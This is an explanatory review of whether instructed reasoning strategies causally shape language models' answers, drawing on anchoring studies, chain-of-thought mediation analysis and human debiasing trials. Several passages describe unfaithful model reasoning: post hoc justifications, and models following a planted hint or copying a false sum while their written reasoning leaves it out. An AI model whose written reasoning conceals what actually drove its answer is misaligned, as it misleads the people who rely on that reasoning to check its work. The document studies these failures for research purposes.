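# Whether instructed reasoning strategies drive language models' answers

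## What it means for a reasoning strategy to drive an answer

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the tokens before it. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that the model writes before its final answer. Models will often write one if simply asked. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, gives the example of a prompt that asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm and tells the model to think step by step. A typical response notes that the third side is missing, adds the squares of the legs to get 169, takes the square root to get 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Splitting a problem into steps like this often improves the answer.

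A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before answering, without being asked, because its developers have trained it to do so. They usually use reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded outputs more likely. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early reasoning models.

A prompt can also tell a model how to reason, for example by filling in a checklist, looking for stereotypes in a first draft, or listing reasons against a first answer. A model may also learn such an instructed strategy from training examples. Many of these strategies come from psychology. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that several biases in social judgement arise because people fail to consider possibilities at odds with what they currently believe, and tested whether telling people to consider the opposite would help. A language model given the same instruction will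 usually write a paragraph that considers the opposite, and its answer may improve, but this doesn't show that the paragraph caused the improvement.

### An estimate and a misleading number

Anchoring is a useful example of a bias because the error can be measured. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, define it as the assimilation of a numeric judgement to a standard that the person considered earlier. In the best-known demonstration, published by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1974, participants judged whether the share of African nations in the United Nations was higher or lower than a number apparently picked by a wheel of fortune, then gave their own estimate. People who saw 65% guessed 45% on average, and people who saw 10% guessed 25%. A 55-point difference between the anchors therefore produced a 20-point difference between the average estimates, a ratio of about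 0.36. Warning people about the distortion does not reduce it, even when they are told its direction.

Language models show something similar. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, put 100 questions to eleven models. Sixty used the two-step format. For example, the researchers asked how many fjords there are in Norway and whether the number is higher or lower than 2,500, then asked again only how many there are. They divided the gap between the median estimates by the gap between the high and low anchors, and counted a question as anchored when the difference was statistically significant and the ratio exceeded 0.4. The ratio for people is usually between 0.4 and 0.6. The other forty questions followed an irrelevant number, such as the result of a slot machine. Across both kinds of question, the share counted as anchored ranged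 from 22% for a large Qwen3 model with reasoning switched on to about 61% for a very small one.

Some newer models are much harder to anchor. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, found that numbers labelled as random output barely moved GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 but pulled the small Qwen3-8B almost the whole distance, with an index of about 0.95. Confidence may partly explain this. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models resisted anchors when they were confident and gave way when they were unsure, whether or not their first estimate was accurate.

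Now suppose, with illustrative figures, a model gets the fjord question with the anchor of 2,500, writes a line or two of reasoning, and answers 2,000. A second prompt adds one sentence telling the model to consider, before answering, reasons why 2,500 might be wrong. This time the model writes that 2,500 looks high, since many inlets on the Norwegian coast are too small to count as fjords, and it answers 1,400. Did considering the opposite bring the estimate down?

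### Instruction, question, reasoning, answer

Let S stand for the instruction, X for the question (including the anchor), M for the written reasoning and Y for the answer. M is short for mediator, a step through which one thing affects another. Anyone who writes a strategy into a prompt hopes that the instruction shapes the reasoning and the reasoning determines the answer (S → M → Y).

Nothing in the way a language model generates text guarantees such a chain. *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) writes the joint probability of reasoning and answer as a product of two factors. In the letters above:

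P(M, Y | S, X) = P(M | S, X) × P(Y | M, S, X)

The factor for Y still includes S because the whole prompt remains available to the model while it writes the answer. The instruction can therefore affect the answer through the reasoning text, directly, or both. In a pure chain, P(Y | M, S, X) would equal P(Y | M, X), meaning that the instruction would make no further difference once the reasoning is written. In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) call the direct path a shortcut and try to block it. They retrain the model and also mask its attention (the operation through which a model draws on earlier tokens) so that answer tokens cannot draw directly on instruction tokens, a restriction that ordinary models lack.

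*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) treats the whole problem statement as one variable and sorts pairs of model and task by causal structure. Some pairs form the chain from problem to reasoning to answer. In others, which have a common cause, the problem shapes both the reasoning and the answer, but the reasoning does not affect the answer. In fully connected pairs, the problem affects the answer both directly and through the reasoning. The fourth structure is isolation, which *Correlation or Causation* (2025) describes as a model returning a memorised answer to the question. A significant portion of the pairs in the 2024 experiments had a common cause or full connection, and larger models did not reliably come closer to the chain. *Correlation or Causation* applies the same scheme to reasoning models and adds that every language model is fully connected to some extent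 because of how it generates text.

### Three claims in one sentence

"Considering the opposite fixed the estimate" packs together three claims that need separate evidence.

- *The instruction changes the answer* (S affects Y). Without the added sentence the estimate is 2,000, and with it 1,400. Comparing the two prompts over many questions is enough to establish this.
- *The text follows the instruction* (S affects M). The model now writes reasons against 2,500 where it wrote none before. Compliance is the usual word: the written reasoning has the form and steps that the instruction asked for. A reader can check it without looking at the answer, although crediting the instruction also takes a look at what the model writes unprompted.
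- *The answer depends on the text* (M affects Y). This is causal dependence: the answer would change in the expected way if the written reasoning changed. Put reasons in favour of 2,500 in place of the reasons against it, and the estimate should climb.

Causal dependence can fail while the other two claims hold. For example, the phrase "might be wrong" in the prompt may be enough to reduce the influence of 2,500, and the model may mention small inlets only because the prompt asked for a remark of that kind. The estimate would fall and the text would follow the instruction, but the model would still answer 1,400 if the remark were replaced with its opposite.

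Crossing the prompts with the texts separates the possibilities. Call the reasoning from the first prompt the plain text and the reasoning from the second the opposing text, and paste each of them under each prompt:

| Prompt | Reasoning before the answer | Estimate if the text does the work | Estimate if the instruction acts directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | Plain text | 2,000 | 2,000 |
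| Instruction | Opposing text | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Instruction | Plain text | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| No instruction | Opposing text | 1,400 | 2,000 |

An ordinary comparison of prompts contains only the top two rows, where the columns agree. The columns differ in the bottom rows. Let Y(s, m) be the answer under prompt s followed by text m, where 0 denotes the plain version of each and 1 the version with the strategy. The direct effect of the instruction is Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0), and its indirect effect, through the text, is Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0). If the instruction affects the answer only through the text, the direct effect is zero and the indirect effect is −600. If it acts only directly, the direct effect is −600 and the indirect effect is zero.

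Real cases tend to combine a direct effect on the answer with an effect that runs through the reasoning text. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) computed both effects for a planted hint, a line attributing one of the answer options to a Stanford professor, in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It looked only at reasoning that never mentioned the hint. The hint's effect through this text was above zero for every model and task, and often about as large as its direct effect. The proportions may differ for instructions, but the result shows that reasoning text can affect the answer even when it never mentions the hint.

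The written reasoning can also show that an answer does not depend on one of its steps. Barez and colleagues describe a solution to the triangle problem that miscalculates the third side as 16 cm, but then adds the correct length, 13 cm, to the other two sides and gets the right perimeter. *Bypassing the Rationale* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) points out that a model can do better with a chain of thought than without one even when its answer has little causal dependence on what the chain contains.

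A strategy may not drive the answer even when the model follows the instruction and the answer depends on the text it writes. Suppose that the text contains reasons against 2,500 and also a rough calculation based on the number of fjords per hundred kilometres of coast. The instruction added the reasons, but the answer follows from the calculation, which the model would have written anyway. S affects M and M affects Y, yet the strategy did not affect the estimate. To credit the strategy, an experiment has to show that the answer depends on the part of the text that the instruction added.

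### Other routes from an instruction to an answer

Psychologists faced this problem before anyone gave such instructions to a computer. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) describes an experimenter who drove a ten-year-old Opel to 60 car mechanics and dealers. He told some of them that he thought it should sell for 2,800 marks and others 5,000, then asked what it was worth. Half of the experts listed arguments against his figure before giving an estimate, and the figure influenced their estimates less. The researchers proposed that an anchor brings to mind facts that agree with it, and that arguing against it brings back facts that don't. They also considered that a mechanic may be reluctant to insult a customer's car, and that asking him why the price is too high gives him permission to be frank, in which case the arguments themselves would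 have no effect. The study therefore checked whether experts who produced more arguments showed a larger correction, as they should if the content of the arguments matters, but which permission alone would not predict.

A language model has no customer to offend, but an instruction can reach its answer by several routes that bypass the prescribed reasoning.

One is that the instruction draws attention to the topic. A sentence about why 2,500 might be wrong marks the number as suspect, whatever reasoning follows. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested a line that contains no argument and only tells the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Averaged over seven models, anchoring fell on all five test items. The drop was 0.015, about a tenth of the average anchoring effect of 0.163, and with five items the result narrowly missed significance (p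 = .057). If the effect is real, drawing attention to the anchor can produce a small part of the reduction that one might credit to considering the opposite. But *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that telling GPT-4 and GPT-4o to ignore an "expert" figure did not reduce its influence, and neither did asking for step-by-step reasoning or for reflection.

A strategy could also affect an answer by giving the model extra computation. Every token a model writes involves another pass through the network, so a strategy that takes two hundred words adds passes before the model gives a number, whatever the words are about. The evidence on whether this reduces anchoring conflicts. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) found the reasoning models o1 and QwQ less susceptible to anchoring in simulated price negotiations, and the two reasoning models in the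 fjord study were the least anchored of the eleven. Kraishan found no benefit when Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no reasoning to an average of about 620 tokens per call. The size of its biases stayed flat, and none of the six biases studied, including anchoring, responded reliably to longer reasoning. Kraishan switched reasoning on and off within the same model, so differences between models cannot explain the result, but the comparison covers only five anchoring items and fairly short reasoning.

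Strategies often change the format of the answer too, and format alone can change an estimate. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the anchoring index of Qwen3-8B fell from about 0.95 to 0.34, while that of another open model, gpt-oss-120b, rose from 0.04 to 0.20. A follow-up experiment on probability problems separated the effect of asking for weights from the effect of using them. Asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points, while using them instead of a plain average of the same five numbers changed the error by only about 0.05 points.

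Finally, an instruction can push a model towards a kind of answer, such as lower numbers, rounder numbers or "it depends". If "consider why 2,500 might be wrong" just makes the model give lower estimates, it will seem to correct anchoring whenever the anchor is too high. When the anchor is too low, the same push would move the estimate further from the truth, which is one reason to test high and low anchors together. Testing both would not detect a general drift towards middling values, which would narrow the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor estimates even if no argument influenced them.

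### Text that comes too late, and text that leaves things out

Post hoc reasoning is text that a model writes after its internal computation has settled the answer, so the answer no longer responds to the text. In the fjord case, the model would settle on 1,400 before writing anything about small inlets, and the paragraph would only justify that figure. An early leaning towards 1,400 is not enough to show this, because the model might still give a different answer if its text turned up a strong reason for a higher figure.

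Incomplete reasoning is a different failing. Perhaps the remark about small inlets does lower the estimate, but the anchor keeps it higher than it would otherwise have been, and the text leaves out the anchor's effect. The answer then depends on the text, but the text describes only part of what produced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava argue that some omission is unavoidable, because a few sentences have to compress a computation spread across a whole network. To support this, they sampled repeatedly and found that one model mentioned the professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts in close to 90% of cases. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because about a 13% chance of mentioning the hint on each attempt would be enough to produce that figure, and most individual texts would still leave the hint out. For two less conspicuous kinds of hint, more attempts made little difference.

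Both failings bear on faithfulness, which means that the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Researchers disagree on what faithfulness includes and measure it in different ways. Barez and colleagues require that the steps be sound, that the answer depend on them, and that they disclose everything that mattered. In their example, someone adds a false hint to the triangle problem, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model copies 32 into its last step without saying where the number came from. Zaman and Srivastava define faithfulness more loosely, as agreement between the explanation and the model's actual process, so a bad argument can be faithful if it led to the answer.

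None of these failures implies an intent to deceive. Models learn from writing in which reasons come before conclusions, so a prompt that asks for reasons makes them more likely to write in that form. They can do this without using the reasons to compute the conclusion.

### Which study can test which claim

The distinction matters most for training. Process supervision gives a model feedback on the steps of its reasoning, either from human raters or from a process reward model, a second model that scores each step. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer. Process supervision acts on the reasoning, M, and can improve the answer, Y, through that reasoning only if Y depends on M.

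Placebo prompts keep a strategy's form and length but drop its relevant content. They come closest to the car dealers' problem because they test whether an instruction's content matters. They don't show whether that content affects the answer through the reasoning the model writes out. Trials in people usually have the same limitation, because people don't write down most of their reasoning.

| Kind of study | What the researchers vary | What it can test |
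|---|---|---|
| Debiasing trials in people | Training or instructions for people | S affects Y, in people |
| The same procedures given to models | The instruction | S affects Y |
| Compliance studies | The instruction, with the text as the outcome | S affects M |
| Placebo prompts | The content of the instruction, with its form held constant | Whether S affects Y because of its content |
| Edits to the written reasoning | The text | M affects Y |
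| Planted cues | A known influence in the question | Whether M reports that influence |
| Measurements inside the model | Nothing, or the model's internal states | Whether the answer was settled before the text; with interventions, M affects Y |

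## Trials of debiasing training in people

Debiasing is training or instruction meant to reduce systematic errors or prejudice in judgement. Psychologists have tested it on people for more than forty years, and most of their disputes are about whether improvements transfer to tasks or settings other than the one used in training. In a smaller group of studies, they have examined whether people who improve are reasoning in the way they were taught.

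### Considering the opposite and being fair

In the first of their two experiments, Lord and colleagues gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. People in this situation tend to find the study that supports their view more convincing and to end up with stronger views. Some participants were told to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. Others had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Telling people to be unbiased did little, but having them consider the opposite result clearly reduced the bias. In the second experiment, participants chose questions to test a guess about a stranger's personality, and considering the opposite again worked better.

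Both instructions suggest that the experimenter is worried about bias, and the appeal to fairness does so more openly. If people only needed a warning, or only wanted to please the experimenter, the appeal to fairness should have worked at least as well as the strategy. The content of the instruction therefore seems to matter. A likely reason is that most people think they are already being fair, so an appeal to fairness gives them nothing new to do. But Lord's participants used the strategy minutes after hearing it, on the same task it described.

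### One session of training

A strategy is more useful if people can apply it weeks later to a problem that nobody has labelled as a test of bias. Daniel Kahneman doubted that training could achieve this. In a 2018 interview quoted in *Rewiring decision-making* (Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti, 2024), he conceded that very long training might cue people to reason, but added that "unfortunately, the world doesn't provide cues."

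*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared a video with a computer game. The 30-minute video defined three biases, acted out examples and recommended remedies such as considering alternative explanations. In the game, which lasted about an hour, players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions that invited the same three biases. After each level, the game explained the biases, showed players how biased their own decisions had been, and set practice problems with immediate feedback. In the first experiment, 243 people in Pittsburgh completed the session, and 196 of them took another test eight weeks later. The second covered three other biases, including anchoring, with 238 people in the session and 192 in a test twelve weeks later.

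The games reduced bias scores by 46% and 32% immediately, and by 35% and 24% at the later tests. The videos reduced them by 19% and 26% immediately, and by 20% and 19% at the later tests.

Some of this improvement carried over to unfamiliar problems. The first experiment used six kinds of problem to measure confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. The game taught only three of the six. Right after playing, people had improved by almost 0.8 standard deviations on both the taught and the untaught kinds. Eight weeks later the improvement was 0.24 on the taught kinds and 0.65 on the untaught ones, though this difference was not significant once the researchers adjusted for starting scores. However, participants had been tested on the same biases before and after training, so they almost certainly knew what the follow-up was about.

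The experiments also tested how well people could recognise the biases. People who watched the first video scored higher on this than people who played the game, with averages of 69 and 59 out of 100, but the players committed the biases less.

Neither experiment had an untrained group, so practice at taking the tests may explain part of the gain. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, describe a later experiment in which some people watched a video unrelated to bias. Eight weeks later, these viewers were less biased than right after watching it, although the games had a larger effect. The reviewers also dismiss the 2015 anchoring results because the questionnaire items were too inconsistent with one another to measure a single tendency.

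*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 71 people who had contributed to one European country's official risk assessment, more than half of all such analysts there, and 118 master's students. They received about 40 minutes of training, made up of a scripted lecture and a group exercise. Confirmation bias fell by similar amounts among the 56 analysts and 116 students with usable answers. It fell on questions about floods and terrorism and on questions unrelated to national risk. Even after training, the analysts gave the biased answer to more than a third of the questions on average. The trial had no untrained group, so here again some of the drop may have come from practice rather than training. The researchers tested everyone straight after the exercise, so it is also unclear how long the drop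 lasted.

In *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 154 Hungarian university students to a trained or an untrained group. The 100 trained students attended a three-hour session on ten biases. For some biases, they only heard a presentation with examples and coping techniques. For the others, they first worked out what several superficially different stories had in common, and later recalled occasions when they had made the error and planned what to do next time. Each half of the trained students got this analogical training for the biases that the other half only heard about. The method addresses the problem that people may know a rule but not notice that a new situation calls for it.

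Four weeks later the students had improved only on a combined score for four statistical biases, such as ignoring sample size. On that score the students with analogical training beat the untrained group but did not significantly beat those who had only heard the presentation. The students did not improve on anchoring, framing effects, overconfidence or the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it). The test had only one question for each bias, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

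### The racing case

Only one of these trials tested people who did not know they were being tested for bias. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, used the missing-neighbour game to train business students at HEC Paris, then looked at how they handled a case in one of their ordinary courses. In the case, which is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, each student led a motor racing team and had to decide whether to race and risk an expensive engine failure, or withdraw at a guaranteed cost. The story and the payoffs favour racing. Two graphs show, by temperature, the engine failures and the races without failures. Only a student who compares them will see that failure is almost certain in the cold weather on race day.

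The course syllabus did not announce the case, and different staff ran the course and the training. Of the 290 students analyzed, 182 had played the game, on average 18 days earlier, and 108 had not. Among those who had played, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of those who had not. Students who had played more than six weeks earlier raced a little more often than those who had played within the previous eleven days (63.2% versus 56.8%), but the difference was not significant.

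The students picked their own training dates, so better decision-makers might have signed up earlier. To check this, the researchers compared only students who played within three days before or after the case, who should be more alike. The gap grew to 48% against 73%. It also remained after the researchers adjusted for grades and for scores on a test of the tendency to reflect before answering. These checks make self-selection a less likely explanation, though they can't replace random assignment.

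It is harder to exclude the possibility that training merely made people more cautious. Withdrawing is both the right answer and the cautious one, so greater caution alone would look like less confirmation bias. Trained students were also less confident in their decisions. When the researchers added confidence to their statistical model, the effect of training remained but was only just significant (p = .047), and confidence in a decision is an imperfect measure of caution about engines.

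Sources differ on the size of the effect. The accepted manuscript, *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, and the article as first published both give a 29% reduction. But the difference between 72.2% and 58.8% is 13.4 percentage points, which is 19% of 72.2%. The journal's abstract page for *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* now gives 19%, with no explanation of the change. The 29% figure was most likely an error. It still appears in a news summary by the Association for Psychological Science, *Debiasing Your Decisions*, and in the 2024 article that quotes Kahneman.

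Korteling and colleagues use the correct number but at one point misread it as the share of students who showed transfer, which they call too low to be substantial. The number is the relative drop in the share of students who chose the worse option. If the two groups were otherwise alike, training changed the decision of about 13 in every 100 students.

Their wider complaint, that there is too little evidence that debiasing helps people decide better in real life, is stronger. They searched for studies that either tested people at least two weeks after training or tested transfer, which they defined strictly as better behaviour in a realistic setting, measured without the person's knowledge. They kept twelve of 52 articles. All twelve tested people after a delay, eleven used games or videos, and only the racing study tested transfer. They also suspect that such training teaches a "trick",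 a rule for testing hypotheses, without changing people's general tendency to favour their own beliefs.

That suspicion may be right, but if people learn a trick in a detective game and use it in a racing decision weeks later, a taught strategy has still transferred. That would not make them less biased in general, but most instructions are meant to do much less. The University of Queensland's *Change my mind* reports a more hopeful result, that training can reverse errors of this kind. None of the single sessions came close to a reversal, but a much longer course did on some problems.

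### A semester of practice

Bishop, Feltz and Conway, in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, followed 397 American undergraduates through one semester. A critical thinking class taught five rules to 113 of them, and the other 284 took other introductory philosophy classes. The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case and asked students to commit to the rule openly. For instance, most students agree that getting acne the day after eating a chocolate bar doesn't show that chocolate causes acne. The class then learned a rhyme ("Causal arguments have holes if they don't have controls") and spent the rest of the semester on mixed problems in which the rule was harder to spot, such as whether capital punishment works. When students got a problem wrong, the teacher reminded them of the easy case.

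Students rated how much reason a set of facts gave for a conclusion, on a scale from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason). In one item, crime falls by 3% in the two years after a new law, and the conclusion is that the law reduced crime. Trained students' average rating fell from 4.3 to 2.7, while the other students' stayed near 4.6. The change was largest for sunk costs, where the trained students' average fell from 5.4 to 1.4 and the other students' stayed at 5.5. The effect of training was between 0.9 and 2 standard deviations for four of the rules. The fifth, on the gambler's fallacy, showed no effect, probably because nearly everyone rejected the bad argument from the start.

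The researchers also included two reasonable arguments among the bad ones, to check whether the class had simply taught students to reject whatever they read. Ratings of the good arguments barely changed over the semester. Sixteen months later, the trained students were slightly more critical of them than the other students were, but the difference was far smaller than for the bad arguments.

At that point only 94 people answered, 28 of them from the critical thinking class. On new questions the trained group still did better on the same four rules, although some of the benefit had faded for arguments about causes and for regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones). Students had chosen their own classes, one of the researchers taught the critical thinking class, and every test had the same format, a statement of facts followed by a conclusion.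 That format may have reminded students of the class, a cue the students in Paris did not have. General education can have similar effects. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* cites evidence that statistical reasoning improves more over a degree in social science than over one in the humanities or natural sciences.

| Trial | People | Training | Compared with | Last test | Result at that test |
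|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morewedge and colleagues | 196 and 192 adults | One game or video | Their own earlier scores | 8 and 12 weeks | Bias 24–35% lower after games, 19–20% after videos |
| Aczel and colleagues | 154 students | One three-hour session | Untrained students, at random | 4 weeks | Better on statistical biases only |
| Sellier and colleagues | 290 students | One game | Students yet to play, not at random | Up to 52 days | 58.8% against 72.2% chose the worse option |
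| Heerma van Voss and colleagues | 56 analysts, 116 students | Lecture and group exercise | Their own earlier scores | Same day | Less confirmation bias in both groups |
| Bishop and colleagues | 397 students, 94 at the last test | One semester | Other philosophy classes, not at random | 16 months | Better on four rules of five |

No trial in the table both randomly assigned some people to receive no training and tested participants without their realising it. The evidence for transfer is therefore encouraging but limited. It is strongest for simple rules that people have practised on many different examples.

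### Whether trained people follow the steps

Improvement after training doesn't show that people used the prescribed reasoning. The games combined definitions, feedback, practice and several strategies. Bishop and colleagues list other possible causes of their result, including grades, social pressure, the rhymes, and reliance on a vague unease about certain arguments instead of on the rule. They say their study cannot identify the mechanism.

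Psychologists use the two-response design, which Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2011, to test whether people need slow reasoning at the moment of answering. People first answer a problem under a tight deadline and, in later versions, while also holding something in memory, such as a pattern of dots in a grid. This leaves them little capacity to work through the problem. They then see the same problem again and answer with as much time as they like. If careful reasoning corrects a mistaken intuition, the first answer should be wrong and the second right.

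Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021), in *From Bias to Sound Intuiting*, applied this design to training on the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. After a short explanation of the solution, many people began to solve such problems correctly. Most of them also got their first, hurried answer right, so they no longer had a wrong intuition to correct. The benefit was still there two months later.

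The training clearly caused the improvement, but it doesn't seem to have worked by making people stop and calculate each time. Perhaps the calculation had become automatic, or perhaps they had learned to recognise this kind of problem and the form of its answer. A person who then explained the algebra would be giving a valid justification that the training had taught, but they would have reached the answer first. The result concerns one family of short puzzles. Students probably couldn't compare two graphs of engine failures in a few seconds while remembering a pattern of dots.

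### Breaking the prejudice habit

The same question arises for prejudice, where the prescribed strategies are meant to become part of everyday life. Devine, Forscher and colleagues (2012), in *Long-Term Reduction in Implicit Race Bias*, treated unintended prejudice as a habit that people can break if they are aware of it, care about it and have ways to counter it. They taught students five strategies:

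- replace a stereotyped response with an unstereotyped one;
- imagine people who contradict the stereotype;
- look for information about the individual;
- take the other person's perspective;
- seek more contact with members of the group.

Other researchers have since adapted this programme for language models.

The study followed 91 students over twelve weeks. Its main outcome was an implicit measure, which infers associations from how quickly people sort words and faces rather than from their stated opinions. Scores fell among students who received the training but not among the others. They fell most among students who were concerned about discrimination or who said they had used the strategies. This suggests that the strategies reduced the scores, but the evidence relies on the students' own reports, and the most motivated students may have been both more likely to report using the strategies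 and more likely to change for other reasons.

*Breaking the Prejudice Habit* (Forscher, Mitamura and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger replication with a different result. Some of the 292 students in the sample received the training, but implicit bias fell in both the trained and untrained groups. The training did make people more concerned about discrimination, more alert to bias in others and more inclined to call it wrong. When the researchers contacted some of the participants again two years later, those who had received the training were more likely to object, on a public online forum, to an essay endorsing racial stereotyping. The training may therefore have changed behaviour, but apparently not by reducing the bias that the implicit test measures.

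*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) examined that link by combining 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Many procedures changed implicit measures, though usually by less than 0.3 standard deviations. Effects on behaviour were smaller still, and the analysis found no evidence that the changes in implicit measures produced them. It could have missed a weak link, because most of the studies used a single short session, and implicit tests and measures of behaviour are both noisy. Even so, a reduction in implicit bias is poor evidence that people will act differently.

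### People's accounts of their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people's accounts of how they reached their answers are often guesses. In one of their demonstrations, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned position, and when the researchers suggested it, almost all of them denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people often explain their choices using general ideas about what makes someone choose a thing, without observing the actual cause. As support, they pointed to cases in which outsiders who had only a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as the people in it.

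Ericsson and Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the value of a report depends on when people give it and what the researcher asks for. People who think aloud while working on a problem can report what is passing through their attention, and these reports usually agree with other evidence about how they solved it. People who are asked about causes afterwards have to remember or infer them, and may never have attended to the cause at all. The two positions are more compatible than the dispute suggests, because Ericsson and Simon accept that people can be wrong about why they chose a pair of stockings, and thinking aloud wouldn't reveal an influence that never reached attention.

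This distinction exposes a weakness in the best evidence that debiasing training works through reasoning. In the racing study, students justified their decisions in writing. Sellier and colleagues had two coders count the arguments without knowing who had been trained. Trained students gave an average of 1.45 arguments for racing, compared with 2.07 among untrained students. Once the statistical model included the numbers of arguments for and against racing, training no longer predicted the decision. We would expect this result if training changed the arguments and the arguments changed the decision.

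The same result would be expected if students decided first and then defended their decisions. Someone who has chosen to withdraw will naturally list few reasons to race. The counts predicted the decision almost perfectly, raising the model's fit from about 0.03 to 0.89 on a scale of 0 to 1. That is at least as consistent with students justifying a decision as with deliberating over one. The researchers warn of this possibility and cite Nisbett and Wilson.

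The texts also show little of the strategy that the game taught, which was to search for evidence against a hypothesis. Trained students gave only slightly more arguments against racing than the others (1.23 and 1.08, not a significant difference), and they paid no more attention to temperature, the decisive evidence. The researchers take this as a sign that both groups read the case equally carefully. These results don't show what the trained students did differently before they decided.

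Other self-reports from these trials are no more reassuring. In the study by Aczel and colleagues, 46% of the trained students said they had since made a decision differently because of what they had learned, yet tests showed no improvement on most of the biases. Heerma van Voss and colleagues asked analysts and students how biased they were compared with other people. Their answers had essentially no relation to the bias they showed, before or after training.

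### A remembered strategy and a prompted one

People who use a strategy weeks after learning it have to notice that a situation calls for it, remember it and make the effort to apply it. Most transfer failures seem to occur at the first step, which is why both the analogical training and the semester-long class concentrated on recognition. A prompted model does not have this difficulty because its prompt contains the instruction, which serves as the cue that Kahneman thought people do not get from the world. Poor transfer in people is therefore no reason to expect a prompted strategy to fail. A model that has learned a strategy from training examples, and gets no reminder in the prompt, is more like the business students.

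A prompted model is more comparable to people who receive an instruction and use it immediately, like Lord's participants or the car experts who listed arguments against a price. Bishop and colleagues mention two experiments from 1998 that are an even closer match. People who first had to write five to ten sentences about what else they could do were less likely to choose the option in front of them, by 0.49 and 0.67 standard deviations. These effects are moderate, but participants may have taken the request to write as a hint that the obvious option was a poor one.

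A chain of thought resembles thinking aloud in that the model writes it before the answer. However, Ericsson and Simon's case for trusting think-aloud reports depends on a theory of human attention and short-term memory, so it does not justify trusting text from a system that works differently. Models do have an advantage as experimental subjects, because a researcher can ask a model the same question with and without an instruction, with no practice effect if each attempt starts from a blank conversation. The researcher can also replace the model's written reasoning before it answers, which psychologists cannot do with a person's thoughts.

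## Human debiasing procedures given to language models

Researchers have since used Devine's five strategies for breaking the prejudice habit as prompts and training data. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) rewrote each strategy as a three-step procedure and gave the procedures to three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-27B). They compared the results with eleven earlier debiasing methods on five social-bias benchmarks.

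Their worked example of stereotype replacement starts from the statement "Women are too emotional to be good leaders."

- *Recognise*: the statement relies on a gender stereotype that equates showing emotion with leading badly.
- *Reflect*: the generalisation is inaccurate and overlooks evidence that emotional intelligence can make leaders more effective.
- *Replace*: leadership ability depends on skills, experience and judgement, whatever the person's gender.

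The other four procedures (counter-stereotypical imaging, individuation, perspective taking and positive contact) break Devine's remaining strategies into steps in the same way. Positive contact differs most from Devine's version. Devine's students learned to seek out members of the stereotyped group, whereas the model is prompted to recall a good experience with a member and use it to challenge the stereotype. A language model has no such experiences, so the ones in the training examples are made up, such as a successful project with a non-binary team lead.

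The researchers gave models the procedures in three ways. The simplest was to put the three steps in the prompt before the question, with or without a worked example. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of chosen examples. Llama-3.3-70B wrote 67,500 candidate examples, each pairing a biased statement with a three-step response, and each training run used 500 of them. The third was guided revision, in which the model first answered the question normally, then received the question again with its own answer, the three steps and a request to revise the answer to remove bias.

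### How much each method helped

The benchmarks use different scales, so Raj and colleagues converted each result into a distance from the value that an unbiased model would produce:

bias score = |observed score − unbiased score|

CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it finds the stereotyped sentence more probable, so an unbiased model should score 50. The bias score is the distance from 50 in either direction. Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.2, a bias score of 15.2. After guided revision it scored 45.8, a bias score of 4.2. With a worked example in the prompt, it preferred the stereotyped sentence only 21% of the time, which is further from 50 than its original score.

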